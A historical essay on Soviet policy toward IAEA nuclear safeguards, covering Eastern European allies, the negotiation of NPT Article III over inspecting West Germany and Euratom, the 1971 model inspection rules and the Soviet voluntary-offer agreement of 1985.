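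Czechoslovakia was an exception to this arrangement. It had its own uranium mines, and its first nuclear power station, at Bohunice, used natural uranium with heavy water. The reactor produced about 560 megawatts of heat at full power, so at one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day it could in theory have made nearly 170 kilograms in 300 days. In 1966 Neumann said that the country meant to keep using this type of reactor. Such plans may explain why the Soviet Foreign Ministry's list of possible nuclear powers that year included an ally. The Bohunice reactor ran badly and closed in 1977 after an accident, and the last of its fuel did not leave for Russia until the late 1990s. Czechoslovakia gave up heavy water for the VVER, which tied it more closely to Soviet fuel.

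Research reactors were a wider exception. In *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies*, Aleksey Lebedev, an employee of the Russian fuel exporter Techsnabexport, writes that the Soviet Union decided where to build them mainly on political grounds and supplied them with highly enriched uranium. He concedes that this did not help non-proliferation. Much of the fuel stayed where it was. Bellona's *From Ukraine peace plans to Kazakh uranium* (2006) reports that Russia had by then recovered 228 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from nine countries, including Libya, Latvia and Uzbekistan. The IAEA estimates that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form could be enough for a bomb, so the recovered uranium might have made up to nine. Russia was still recovering fuel fifteen years after the Soviet collapse, which shows that Soviet control of fuel was less complete than the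 Soviet Union's power-station contracts suggest.

Safeguards also left out much of what Moscow would have wanted to hide. East Germany and Czechoslovakia had been important sources of uranium for Soviet bombs, but NPT safeguards do not cover mines. The model agreement requires a state to report its exports of uranium ore only when they go to a non-nuclear-weapon state, so shipments to the Soviet Union did not have to be reported. Inspectors could check used fuel until it left Bulgaria or Hungary, after which Moscow had only to confirm that it had arrived. The inspectors also had no role at the bases where Soviet forces kept their own nuclear weapons.

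The nuclear power stations in Eastern Europe, however, were of the same kind as the one at Novovoronezh in Russia, so an inspector in East Germany could learn a lot about the design of a Soviet power station. Moscow accepted this without much difficulty, so protecting the secrets of its civilian reactors was probably not its main reason for refusing inspection at home.

Safeguards in Eastern Europe placed little burden on the Soviet Union, and in Czechoslovakia they may have been useful to it. The allies depended on Soviet fuel and had Soviet troops nearby, which kept the burden small but also made safeguards less necessary, since an ally in that position would have found it hard to build a bomb in secret. This supports the sceptical explanation, but only from Moscow's side.

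### Poland

The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, had his own reasons for wanting inspectors in West Germany, and for a time he took the danger of a West German bomb more seriously than Moscow did. *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation 1963-1965* (Selvage, 2001), which draws largely on Polish and East German party archives, traces his quarrel with Nikita Khrushchev over the treaty. Gomułka worried most about Poland's western border, which West Germany did not accept. He feared that the Soviet Union might make a deal with the Germans at Poland's expense, as he thought it had at Rapallo in 1922.

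In early October 1963 the Soviet Foreign Ministry informed Gomułka that Moscow was ready to sign a treaty that did not forbid NATO's Multilateral Force. The Soviets thought it would be enough if the Americans promised to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany's direct command. Gomułka called an emergency meeting of his Politburo and telephoned Khrushchev to say he was sending a letter about China and Germany. Khrushchev told him to send it to the Chinese. In the letter, dated 8 October, Gomułka argued that West Germany would pay 40 per cent of the cost of the force and so become the second power in NATO. He called the Soviet plan a unilateral concession.

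Khrushchev sent a deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, to Warsaw, but Kuznetsov did not change Gomułka's mind. Khrushchev and Gomułka met in secret in January 1964 and argued about the force, China and Khrushchev's wish for better relations with Bonn. That summer Khrushchev's son-in-law, Aleksei Adzhubei, visited West Germany and talked freely about possible concessions. Polish intelligence recorded him, and Gomułka protested to Moscow. After Khrushchev's fall in October, Gomułka told his central committee that Poland would always demand a say in matters that deeply concerned it.

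These events also weaken the German explanation of Soviet policy in 1963. Four months after the Soviet vote for safeguards in Vienna, Khrushchev was willing to accept a looser ban on West German access to nuclear weapons than his Polish ally wanted. Selvage thinks Khrushchev hoped a treaty would put pressure on China. Moscow did not insist on linking the treaty to the Multilateral Force until late 1964, after Khrushchev had left office and China had tested its bomb.

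Poland was also willing to discuss foreign inspection before Moscow was. Moscow opposed the freeze Gomułka proposed in December 1963, and Selvage notes that it objected in particular to the verification measures. Although Moscow now supported the IAEA, its objection followed Zorin's rule of 1961, because inspectors would have been checking weapons that their owners were allowed to keep, some of which might have been Soviet. Billig's 1966 offer covered only civilian plants, so Warsaw could get inspectors into West Germany without asking Moscow to show them anything military.

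### East Germany and recognition

East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, also cared about West German weapons, but he cared more about persuading other governments that his country was a state. Bonn claimed to speak for all Germans, and its Western allies supported that claim.

Kuznetsov explained the Soviet plan to Ulbricht and his colleagues in East Berlin on 11 October 1963, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Discussion between Soviet Marshal V. V. Kuznetsov and the SED Politburo* (1963). (The SED was East Germany's ruling party, and Kuznetsov was not a marshal.) He said that the main goal was "to bind West Germany's hands", and that Moscow could go on opposing the Multilateral Force after signing. Ulbricht, unlike Gomułka, agreed, but he warned that the West would claim that only East Germany still objected to the force. He worried about how this would look to West German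 voters, whom he hoped to win over, and wanted a louder campaign. Nobody mentioned inspectors in the published part of the discussion.

Within three months, just as Gomułka was preparing to make his freeze proposal official, East Germany proposed that the two German states agree with each other to renounce nuclear weapons. The proposal reflected Ulbricht's priorities, interfered with Poland's plan and annoyed the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki. Selvage explains that it in effect made recognition of East Germany a precondition for arms control in Central Europe, which the West was bound to reject.

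The telegram of September 1966 followed the same pattern. Poland asked only that West Germany accept inspectors, while East Germany also asked for equality with West Germany and a seat in the IAEA. Even the term "accession" to the safeguards system suggested a treaty among sovereign states, although the system was a set of rules that each government accepted through its own agreement with the IAEA. If Ulbricht had wanted only to prevent a West German bomb, he would have had good reason to make the offer easier to accept.

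In 1970 Moscow proposed that the IAEA safeguard a shipment of slightly enriched uranium from the Soviet Union to East Germany. American analysts saw this as basically an attempt to improve East Germany's international status. The CIA's *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971) calls it the only Soviet gesture comparable to the American decision to let the agency take over safeguards on US exports. The uranium would have been hard to misuse, and the Soviet Union was going to supply it anyway. But an agreement on its inspection would have required an international organisation to deal with East Germany as a government.

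The NPT offered East Germany another route. Moscow, Washington and London could each receive signatures and ratifications as depositaries, so East Germany could join through Moscow without American recognition. By March 1971 it was among some 26 states waiting to negotiate with the IAEA. The resulting agreement, the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between the German Democratic Republic*, came into force in 1972, before East Germany belonged to either the agency or the United Nations. It joined both in 1973, after signing a treaty on relations with West Germany.

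East Germany had thus accepted inspectors without first obtaining the membership it had called indispensable. It probably lost nothing by this, since the agreement gave it some of the standing it wanted. Inspection was itself a benefit to East Germany, and Moscow could provide it while giving up almost nothing.

### Romania

Moscow could not decide for all its allies, as Romania showed in January 1965. Warsaw Pact leaders met in Warsaw that month to approve a draft non-proliferation treaty, which East Germany had written under close Soviet supervision. Romania refused to support it until China had been consulted. Gomułka argued at length that the Chinese had no reason to object, and the Romanian premier, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, replied that it would be simpler to ask them. Because the alliance required unanimity, the draft failed. Leonid Brezhnev, the new Soviet leader, said Moscow would present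 its own draft to the United Nations and each ally could decide whether to support it.

Romania did not join the campaign over West Germany at the 1966 conference. The IAEA's *Official Record of the One Hundred and Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1967) contains a long speech by the Romanian delegate, Pele, on training, research and nuclear power. He called for relations based on sovereignty and non-interference, and for China's admission to the agency. He did not mention safeguards, the Polish and Czechoslovak offers, or East Germany. The omission was unlikely to be an oversight, because Byelorussia's delegate had praised all three governments' initiatives earlier that afternoon.

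Romania had asked for equal control in Geneva and did not get it, but it still signed the NPT in 1968 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. Inspection by an international agency may have suited a government that wanted to depend less on Moscow. In the late 1970s Romania turned to Canada for its power reactors, which ran on natural uranium and so would not need Soviet enriched fuel. Canada supplied nuclear material only under safeguards, so accepting the IAEA's inspectors made it easier for Romania to do without Soviet control.

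The inspectors had also missed a violation in Romania. In 1992, after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the new Romanian government told the IAEA that a laboratory at Pitești had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. It invited the agency to investigate, and the Board reported the violation to the Security Council for information. The amount was about one sixty-thousandth of the 6 kilograms needed for a bomb and does not prove that Romania had a serious weapons programme, but a government that separates even a little plutonium learns how it is done. The research centre at Pitești had an American-built reactor, so Soviet fuel contracts offered no protection there. The claim that Moscow already controlled its allies' nuclear work was weakest for Romania, which had moved furthest away from Moscow.

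### Orders, persuasion and consent

Poland had wanted West Germany kept away from nuclear weapons since the 1950s, so it did not need Moscow's instructions to ask for inspectors there. Selvage warns against the kind of reasoning that would treat Romania as independent and the other allies as obedient. When scholars could not read Eastern European archives, they measured independence by open disagreement, so they could not tell an ally that shared Moscow's aims from one that obeyed its orders.

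An ally's name on a public proposal does not reliably indicate whether the idea came from Moscow either. The Gomułka Plan was a Polish idea that Moscow disliked, whereas the East German draft treaty of 1965 was largely a Soviet project. The offers of September 1966 could have been an allied initiative or a Soviet one. Morokhov told Seaborg privately that month that Moscow would have to arrange for Eastern Europe to accept safeguards, which suggests that the Soviet Union expected to decide the matter. But he had reason to make Moscow's influence seem like something it could trade.

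The papers that governments exchanged before 20 September 1966 would be the best evidence. If Moscow gave orders, the papers should show that its embassies in Warsaw, Prague and East Berlin delivered a text, or at least the wording of the condition, before any of the three governments had discussed the matter. If Moscow used persuasion, the record would look more like that of Kuznetsov's visits in 1963, when he explained the Soviet reasoning, listened to objections and asked for understanding. If Poland acted on its own initiative, the papers should show that its officials drafted the offer and then asked for Soviet approval. It would also help to know whether any ally asked for something in return, such as a better price for fuel, and whether any worried about what inspectors might find.

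So far, the evidence that an ally was willing to accept safeguards is strongest for Poland, because Gomułka had argued for inspection in Central Europe against Soviet objections. East Germany was also willing, because it wanted recognition.

Czechoslovakia's motives are harder to judge. Onderco's *Czechoslovakia in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* describes instructions from March 1962 that told Czechoslovak delegates to prevent a West German bomb at any cost, and similar instructions from November 1967. This suggests a real and lasting interest in preventing one. But Czechoslovakia at first opposed a nuclear test ban because it rejected any verification, then praised the 1963 treaty once Moscow had agreed to it. Given how quickly it changed its position, it may well have been following Soviet policy on safeguards too.

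Hungary and Bulgaria showed the fewest signs of having their own view on safeguards. In 1966 they welcomed an offer that others had made, and in 1970 they accepted inspectors because the treaty required it. Neither had a border dispute with Germany or needed diplomatic recognition, and both were about to buy Soviet power stations. If Moscow did give orders on safeguards, historians would have the best chance of finding them in Budapest and Sofia.

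## How strict an inspection of West Germany Moscow settled for

Moscow could expect Hungary and Bulgaria to admit inspectors, but it needed American help to get them into West Germany. From November 1966 to January 1968 the superpowers negotiated Article III of the NPT, while Washington tried to win over Bonn and the other Euratom governments. The terms Moscow insisted on and those it gave up are reasonable evidence of how much it valued inspection itself. Soviet leaders had reason to demand early IAEA inspections with wide access if they seriously expected a West German bomb, but they could leave such details for later if they mainly wanted West Germany to sign.

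The main drafts differed over who would inspect the Euratom countries and by when:

| Draft | Safeguards on a non-nuclear member of Euratom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| American, August 1965 | IAEA "or equivalent" | None |
| Soviet, 17 November 1966 | IAEA | None |
| American, 17 November 1966 | International, with no agency named | None |
| American, 24 March 1967 | Euratom's at first, with the IAEA checking them; the IAEA's own if the two could not agree | Three years |
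| Soviet, 1 September 1967 | IAEA, under an agreement made alone or with other states | About two years |
| Joint, 18 January 1968 | Those set out in an agreement with the IAEA, made alone or with other states | About two years |

### From "or equivalent" to "international"

American officials first considered stricter terms than those in their 1965 draft. In May 1964 William Foster, director of ACDA, proposed an agreement under which non-nuclear states would accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful activities, according to the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). The draft of August 1965 only asked states to cooperate in applying safeguards, and the words "or equivalent" let the Euratom countries rely on their own inspectors. Timerbaev attributes the weak wording to NATO allies, especially Britain and Italy. The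 US Atomic Energy Commission criticised it sharply. In July 1966 Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, told the Geneva committee that safeguards should be compulsory for non-nuclear states, but he kept the reference to equivalent safeguards, so West Germany could still have met the obligation without admitting new inspectors.

On 17 November 1966, at the end of their talks in New York, the two delegations exchanged one-sentence drafts. Both would have obliged non-nuclear states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The Soviet draft named the IAEA and would have ended Euratom's role under the treaty, but it set no rules for how often inspectors could come, what they could see or when inspections would begin.

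The Soviet draft is consistent with the two conditions for mandatory safeguards that Seaborg reported to Rusk the next month, which were that the Soviet Union be exempt and that Euratom not have equal standing. Neither condition concerned the quality of inspection, although Morokhov had told Seaborg in September that the agency's safeguards were not strict enough.

Washington was already closer to Moscow than to Bonn on who should carry out inspections. On 29 December Foster told President Johnson that he personally favoured IAEA inspection, because Moscow would not accept a system in which America's allies inspected each other. Rusk said on television that he trusted Euratom's inspectors but did not know how to convince 120 other countries, some of which might form small "families" and inspect themselves. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, warned of Soviet and Arab equivalents of Euratom,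 which he called "Sovatom" and "Arabatom".

### West German aims

In February 1967 Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the West German disarmament commissioner, set out Bonn's aims at a meeting of government departments. Bonn would have preferred a treaty with no article on safeguards. If there had to be one, it wanted safeguards limited to the treaty's purpose and applied to civilian plants in nuclear and non-nuclear states alike. It also wanted to protect Euratom's interests and to replace some inspection with automatic instruments at key points in the fuel cycle. This list comes from Timerbaev, who was negotiating for the other side, but Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, said much the same in public when he told the West German parliament on 27 April that it would be enough to check nuclear material at a few key places, with automatic devices wherever possible.

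Bonn's stated reason was fear of industrial espionage. West German companies hoped to sell reactors abroad in competition with companies from the nuclear powers, whose own plants would be exempt from inspection. An inspector from one of those countries might take home what he had learned. Goldschmidt writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that West Germany, Japan and Italy would give up the bomb only if they had complete freedom in civilian nuclear energy. Timerbaev's book, apparently quoting Seaborg, adds the less charitable explanation that some governments disliked renouncing nuclear weapons but could not respectably say so, and complained about commercial disadvantages instead.

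Bonn's preference for instruments suggests that the worry about secrets was at least partly real. Suppose fuel containing 100 kilograms of plutonium enters a reprocessing plant, and 99 kilograms should leave as product and 1 kilogram in the waste. If 6 kilograms went missing, instruments at the entrance and exits would reveal the loss without showing anyone the chemistry in between. But they would register nothing if the operator brought in unrecorded fuel through another door. An inspector walking around the plant might notice that door, so relying on instruments protected West German industry but made inspection less thorough.

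### A formula without Euratom's name

On 24 March 1967 Foster gave Roshchin a draft with a transition period. States already under another international safeguards system would at first help the IAEA verify how well that system worked. Within three years they would have to agree on a lasting arrangement with the agency or accept the IAEA's own safeguards. Diplomats called this provision the "guillotine".

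The West German coalition rejected the draft, although Brandt thought it acceptable. The Soviets did not want a transition period. In a paper from that year, quoted by Timerbaev, the Foreign Ministry said that IAEA control should begin quickly. In Washington, Hughes (1967) reported on 12 April, in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, that Moscow insisted on an article that mentioned only the IAEA.

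Yet the guillotine clause was probably the most useful one for a government that wanted inspectors in West Germany. On a plain reading, it would have put West Germany under full IAEA safeguards as soon as the country ratified in 1975, because the three-year deadline would already have passed. No later draft penalized delay so explicitly.

Moscow showed some interest in the quality of inspection that spring. On 19 April Georgy Arkadyev, the Soviet representative at the IAEA, proposed an eight-member committee to make the agency's safeguards more effective. The Americans asked him to wait, because they did not want an open examination of the system while governments were deciding whether to rely on it. By September Arkadyev was instead proposing a resolution that the agency was ready for the task. The committee might have improved inspection, but the resolution would mainly have helped to exclude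 Euratom, which Timerbaev writes was its obvious purpose.

Excluding Euratom also faced a legal obstacle. According to the U.S. Department of State, Foster reminded Roshchin on 26 August that Euratom owned the fissionable material in its member countries and had four facilities that host-country officials could not inspect without Euratom's consent. An agreement with Bonn alone would therefore not have given the IAEA access to everything in West Germany.

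The negotiators had begun to find a way around this in May and June. Timerbaev recalls that a Soviet colleague, Antyasov, pointed to the treaty for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, which let its members make either multilateral or bilateral agreements with the IAEA. Timerbaev put the idea to George Bunn of ACDA on a mountain railway above Montreux. A non-nuclear state would have to reach an agreement with the IAEA, either individually or together with other states. The Euratom countries could then negotiate as a group, and the non-proliferation treaty would not have to mention Euratom. Bunn saw this as a way to put off the argument over how much the IAEA would do in Western Europe.

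While the two governments were still working on the wording of Article III, the inspection article, they submitted identical draft treaties on 24 August with only a heading in its place. Johnson had suggested this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June, and West Germany protested before giving in. Publishing the draft did not commit Moscow to signing a treaty without an inspection article, but it now had to settle the article while other governments were already debating the rest.

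On 1 September Roshchin offered a full text. Its timetable, which the treaty kept, ran about two years because the Soviet delegation's instructions ruled out the three years Foster had proposed. The text required "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards" by name and adopted procedures from the agency's 1965 system. Inspectors could visit plants that contained nuclear material or were going to contain it. Allowing visits before a plant started up was fairly strict, because an inspector could then learn where someone might hide a pipe.

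Otherwise Roshchin had conceded a lot. Soviet diplomats told the Americans privately that Euratom could negotiate for its members. Foster considered the draft the best compromise available. He told Washington that it had no guillotine clause, which would have imposed IAEA safeguards automatically after a deadline, and that the Euratom states could delay ratifying if their talks with the IAEA "became sticky", which is more or less what they did.

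Each delegation sent the text home as the other's proposal, so it reached Washington as the "Roshchin plan" and Moscow as the "Foster plan". Timerbaev says the confusion nearly ruined the plan. The negotiators in Geneva had evidently gone further than they thought either capital would go on its own.

### Objections in Western Europe

The Wilson Center's *European Commission to the Council of Ministers on the Russian Draft* (1967) records that on 13 September the Commission drew its member governments' attention to the gradual convergence of the Soviet and American positions. West Germany's ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, said that the Soviet draft was the first sign that Moscow understood safeguards. But he found it more objectionable than the American one, because it extended inspection to plants as well as material and did not say that the IAEA would verify Euratom's system instead of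 carrying out a second set of inspections. He also doubted that the phrase "together with other States" could cover Euratom, which was an organisation with its own powers, not a group of states.

Soviet negotiators would not remove that doubt in the treaty itself. According to the U.S. Department of State, Roshchin told Fisher on 22 September that the paragraph had involved great difficulty, and that any attempt to introduce Euratom would endanger the whole project. Three days later Gromyko made the text slightly firmer by changing "may" to "shall" in the clause on states concluding agreements with the IAEA. But Moscow was less strict about what would happen in the plants than about the treaty's wording, and it was willing to let the Americans announce that an agreement with Euratom was possible.

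Fisher told Rusk that the United States had to decide whether to demand an explicit arrangement for Euratom even if that meant no treaty. He did not think the demand was worth the risk. He argued that the IAEA would in practice have to rely heavily on Euratom, because Euratom's safeguards were effective and the IAEA would have much more work once the treaty came into force.

On 5 October Washington told its allies that it could accept the Soviet draft. Schaetzel (1967), in *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, gave Euratom the same message. The Americans expected the agreement to fall between duplicating Euratom's inspections and merely reading its records. The IAEA should use existing records and safeguards where it could, but it had to be able to satisfy itself that nobody had diverted any material.

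Brandt replied in a personal letter to Rusk that West Germany had already stopped demanding that the treaty apply safeguards to everyone. He said it could go no further than letting the IAEA verify Euratom's work, and would not accept "double controls". By 17 November, West Germany and Euratom's four other non-nuclear members had agreed on a common position, which Douglas-Scott (1967), an Australian diplomat in Brussels, sent home in *Memorandum from Douglas-Scott to Department of External Affairs* while it was still secret. They wanted safeguards on material rather than facilities, and an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA based on verification of Euratom's safeguards. They also did not want a deadline that would weaken their negotiating position.

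### The text of January 1968

The American draft of 2 November met some of the five's wishes. It left out the sentence on inspecting plants and changed a state's basic obligation from accepting IAEA safeguards as such to accepting safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA.

The September text started from the agency's existing rules, to which West Germany would have had to negotiate exceptions, whereas the new text made West Germany's obligations depend on an agreement it had yet to negotiate. The American text still tied the result to the agency's statute and safeguards system, so West Germany could not simply substitute Euratom's safeguards. But the change gave governments that disliked the 1965 rules a chance to rewrite them.

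Britain had suggested similar wording in October. According to the U.S. Department of State, American officials then thought Moscow would refuse any version that did not explicitly say "IAEA safeguards". Soviet diplomats said they preferred the September text, and Timerbaev admits that they kept pressing for it partly to make Washington hurry Bonn along. They also protested against leaving out plants, but in the end they accepted both changes.

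Moscow still nearly lost the safeguards requirement because of West German opposition. Two senior State Department officials, Philip Farley and Henry Owen, proposed that the treaty recommend safeguards rather than require them. ACDA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. In December Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, urging him to accept the safeguards article, and on 18 January 1968 the superpowers submitted a complete treaty in Geneva.

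The agreed Article III covered nuclear material both inside and outside major plants, as well as activities the state controlled abroad. The five non-nuclear Euratom members failed to remove the deadline, but the text came closer to their position on plants and allowed the agreement they wanted between Euratom and the IAEA. The preamble supported research into instruments at "certain strategic points", as Bonn had hoped, and Article III required that safeguards not hamper economic or technological development.

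### Why Moscow accepted it

Timerbaev gives several Soviet reasons for accepting the weaker wording. Moscow thought the formula would still bring the IAEA into the Euratom countries, where it would check Euratom's reports and carry out its own inspections. Since the safeguards covered all nuclear material, they would also cover the reactors that contained it. And the text gave Western Europe no formal privilege, because the socialist countries could have set up their own system and made a similar agreement.

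Timerbaev adds that Moscow counted on France, Belgium and the Netherlands to watch West German plants in their own interest. This was a sensible calculation, but it relied on the same inspection by allies that Soviet speeches condemned. Either Moscow had exaggerated its distrust to get the IAEA into the treaty, or its officials reassured themselves with this argument after deciding to compromise. It is difficult to tell which, because Timerbaev was writing some thirty years later and does not cite a document for this point.

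The compromise also weakened Moscow's position by moving the argument from Geneva, where the Americans could not complete the article without Soviet consent, to Vienna. The British ambassador to NATO pointed out in September 1967 that Euratom's potential friends held a majority on the IAEA's Board there. Moscow would have tried to settle the details of inspection in the treaty if it had cared about them most, so leaving them to Vienna showed that it wanted an early treaty more.

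Moscow could argue that a delay would have been worse. Without a treaty, West Germany would have had no obligation to admit the IAEA, and the officials who wanted to make safeguards voluntary might have won the next argument in Washington. Goldschmidt, who considered verification of West Germany the main Soviet aim, thought Moscow had conceded little. He writes that the treaty merely treated Euratom like the national accounting systems of other countries, which the IAEA also checks. Whether the concession was small depended on how much checking the IAEA would do.

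### The inspection rules of 1971

The Board set up a committee in April 1970 to write the model agreement, INFCIRC/153. The Wilson Center's *Agreement Between the Government of … and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1968), from the Russian Foreign Ministry's files, is a stricter model agreement for parties to the NPT, written in Russian with no named author. It applied the 1965 rules to everything. A government would have had to report each new plant within thirty days of starting to build it, and to let the IAEA station inspectors permanently in the country. If Soviet officials wrote it, they wanted considerably more than the committee produced, but they may only have kept a copy of someone else's draft.

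INFCIRC/153 asks for information about a new plant only before nuclear material arrives there. Besides limiting routine visits to strategic points, it puts a ceiling on how much inspection a plant can receive, which the model counts in days of work by one inspector, with 300 such days to a year. A reactor can have up to a sixth of a year:

300 ÷ 6 = 50 inspector-days a year

For a plant that handles plutonium the limit is 30 × √E, where E is the larger of the amount it holds and the amount it processes in a year, in kilograms. With 400 kilograms that gives:

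30 × √400 = 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days a year

A plant with four times as much plutonium could get only twice as much inspection. An inspector-day is at most eight hours, so keeping one inspector in the plant round the clock uses three a day, and 600 would last 200 days. The limits therefore allow serious inspection but do not guarantee it, because the agency may do much less.

The Americans won some important powers for inspectors in the committee. The CIA reported in March 1971 that inspectors would be able to come at 24 hours' notice, stay continuously where necessary and even live in the country. West Germany and Japan had wanted more notice, but they accepted the rules after the committee stated that the IAEA would have no say in plant design and that inspectors would disturb operators as little as possible. The final text requires 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium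 enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for most others, including power reactors.

The Soviet role in writing these rules is much harder to trace. The CIA's account credits the United States and hardly mentions the Soviet delegation. Timerbaev says only that West Germany, Japan and others tried to weaken the procedures, and that the committee slowly overcame the problems. He does record a gap that Moscow had accepted during the treaty negotiations. A non-nuclear state may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a warship, since a submarine reactor is not an explosive. The committee wrote this exemption into the model agreement, but Timerbaev says no party to the treaty had used it by 1999.

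Outside the committee, Moscow was pressing for significantly more Soviet staff at the agency. In September 1970 it objected strenuously to permanent seats on the Board for Italy and West Germany, but the General Conference recommended them anyway. The CIA also found the Soviets "most anxious" to have the IAEA inspect a new British, Dutch and West German project to enrich uranium in centrifuges. This was a reasonable priority, because a centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators rearrange the machines.

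The project also showed that Article III did not limit what West Germany's nuclear industry could build. Goldschmidt explains that Bonn read the treaty as permitting everything short of a nuclear explosion, including uranium enrichment and plutonium production. Bonn took this permission to override the tighter limits that Adenauer had accepted in 1954, and none of its Western European allies objected. Moscow had obtained inspection of the industry but no limit on it, so the quality of inspection became more important.

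### Euratom's agreement with the IAEA

In March 1971 Euratom could not begin to negotiate. The CIA blamed France, which argued that any IAEA role in Euratom's safeguards would violate the Euratom treaty. In return for its consent, France wanted to exempt its own civilian plants from Euratom inspection. France's position was awkward for Brandt, now chancellor, whose opponents said he should have obtained French commitments before signing the NPT. It also weakened the Soviet calculation that West Germany's partners would use Euratom inspection to watch the Germans, since France seemed more interested in escaping that inspection itself.

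Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA signed the safeguards agreement on 5 April 1973, and it came into force on 21 February 1977. Euratom kept its own accounts and inspectors, and the IAEA verified Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Under a protocol, IAEA inspectors would visit at the same time as Euratom's and in some cases only observe them. This was close to the verification Bonn had asked for in 1967, although the IAEA's right to take measurements made it more than an inspection of paperwork.

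The two organisations still had to settle what the IAEA would do at each kind of plant, and Timerbaev says the IAEA began work in the Euratom countries only in 1978. On 3 February that year, Morokhov brought Paul Warnke a written complaint, since published by the State Department, which described safeguards in Euratom's non-nuclear countries as one of the main issues still unsolved. The United States had proposed a compromise under which the IAEA would inspect light-water power reactors four times a year. Moscow supported this, and Euratom's negotiators had accepted it in principle. But some governments, "above all the FRG", were trying to change the terms before the European Community's ministers met on 7 February.

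Four visits a year were not many. Two inspectors spending three days at a reactor each time would use 24 of the 50 inspector-days that INFCIRC/153 allows. The interval matters because the IAEA assumes that a state could turn the plutonium in used fuel into a weapon in one to three months. The agency might learn of a theft just in time if it visited every three months, but could easily learn too late if it visited less often.

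Moscow was more worried about plants that separated plutonium. Euratom's representatives had provisionally accepted continuous inspection there, but according to the Soviet paper they were undermining it in the practical arrangements. Moscow had for years accused West Germany of resisting inspection, so the complaint should be treated with some caution. But American officials in Vienna reported in December 1977 that the IAEA's staff also expected Euratom to oppose stricter safeguards.

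Moscow had obtained more than West Germany's agreement to inspection in principle. West Germany was legally bound to account for all its peaceful nuclear material to the IAEA, which could make its own measurements and had the Soviet Union on its Board. But ten years after the superpowers agreed on Article III, the IAEA was only starting work in West Germany, and Bonn could still dispute how often inspectors would come. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, finds that governments made the same kind of compromise throughout the history of safeguards, knowing it would weaken the system but thinking imperfect control better than none.

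The 1978 complaint is also good evidence that Moscow wanted the inspection to work. West Germany had ratified the NPT almost three years earlier, so Soviet diplomats no longer needed the issue to get it to join. They raised it privately with the Americans and discussed visits per year and continuous presence at reprocessing plants, which would have had little propaganda value. In the Geneva negotiations in 1967, Moscow had put the treaty ahead of strict inspection, and it was now trying to recover some of that strictness through the IAEA in Vienna.

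## Whether Moscow would accept inspectors at home: the 1985 agreement

When Morokhov complained in February 1978 that West Germany was still bargaining over inspections, the IAEA had no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had promised ten years earlier to open their civilian plants. Moscow made a smaller offer in 1982, and the first inspectors arrived under it in August 1985.

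### The offers of December 1967

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could also apply them to all nuclear activities in the United States, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both offers responded to non-nuclear states' fear that safeguards would put them at a disadvantage against the nuclear powers, according to Houck's *Добровольное предложение США о применении гарантий*, a Russian-language IAEA publication on the history of the American offer.

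West Germany and Japan were the most important of these states. The American offer exposed West German reactor exporters' competitors to the same inspectors. It also helped make up for the Soviet exemption, as Canada had asked in September.

The offers could not make the burden equal, because the IAEA had no reason to spend much of its budget on inspecting countries that already had nuclear weapons. If the United States listed 200 plants and the agency inspected five, an American operator would have a one-in-forty chance of inspection, while a West German operator would be certain of it. But an American company could no longer promise its customers that foreigners would never see its plant.

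The Soviet Union did not match the American and British offers. It held that control should follow disarmament, so in its view inspectors had nothing to verify in a state that kept its weapons. Washington and London had also now dealt with the main objection to the Soviet exemption, without any concession from Moscow.

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary-offer agreements, under which the IAEA may inspect civilian plants that the state itself lists:

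| State | Agreement signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1976 | August 1978 |
| United States | November 1977 | December 1980 |
| France | July 1978 | September 1981 |
| Soviet Union | February 1985 | June 1985 |
| China | September 1988 | September 1989 |

West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so both relied on a promise when they joined. Even after the British agreement came into force, its detailed arrangements still needed approval. The European Commission was asking member governments to approve them as late as October 1979, in its *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"*. France had not joined the NPT but made an offer too, and the IAEA's Board approved its agreement in February 1978. Houck writes that this encouraged other states to accept safeguards.

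The agreements also differed in scope. The American and British offers covered all civilian activities except those each government withheld for national security reasons. France, the Soviet Union and China each chose what to include, so they did not have to justify leaving a plant out.

### The Soviet offer of 1982

By the end of 1981 the Soviet Union was the only nuclear-weapon state in the NPT without such an agreement. It made its offer at the UN General Assembly's second special session on disarmament, in June and July 1982. The best-known Soviet announcement there was a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Brezhnev gave that pledge in capital letters in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982), which did not mention the IAEA.

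The offer appears in a long Soviet memorandum, *Averting the growing nuclear threat and curbing the arms race* (1982), which the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva circulated that August. The Soviet government noted that many non-nuclear countries wanted the nuclear states to place some peaceful installations under IAEA control. It said it was ready, as an act of goodwill, to place "several atomic power plants and some research reactors" under such control.

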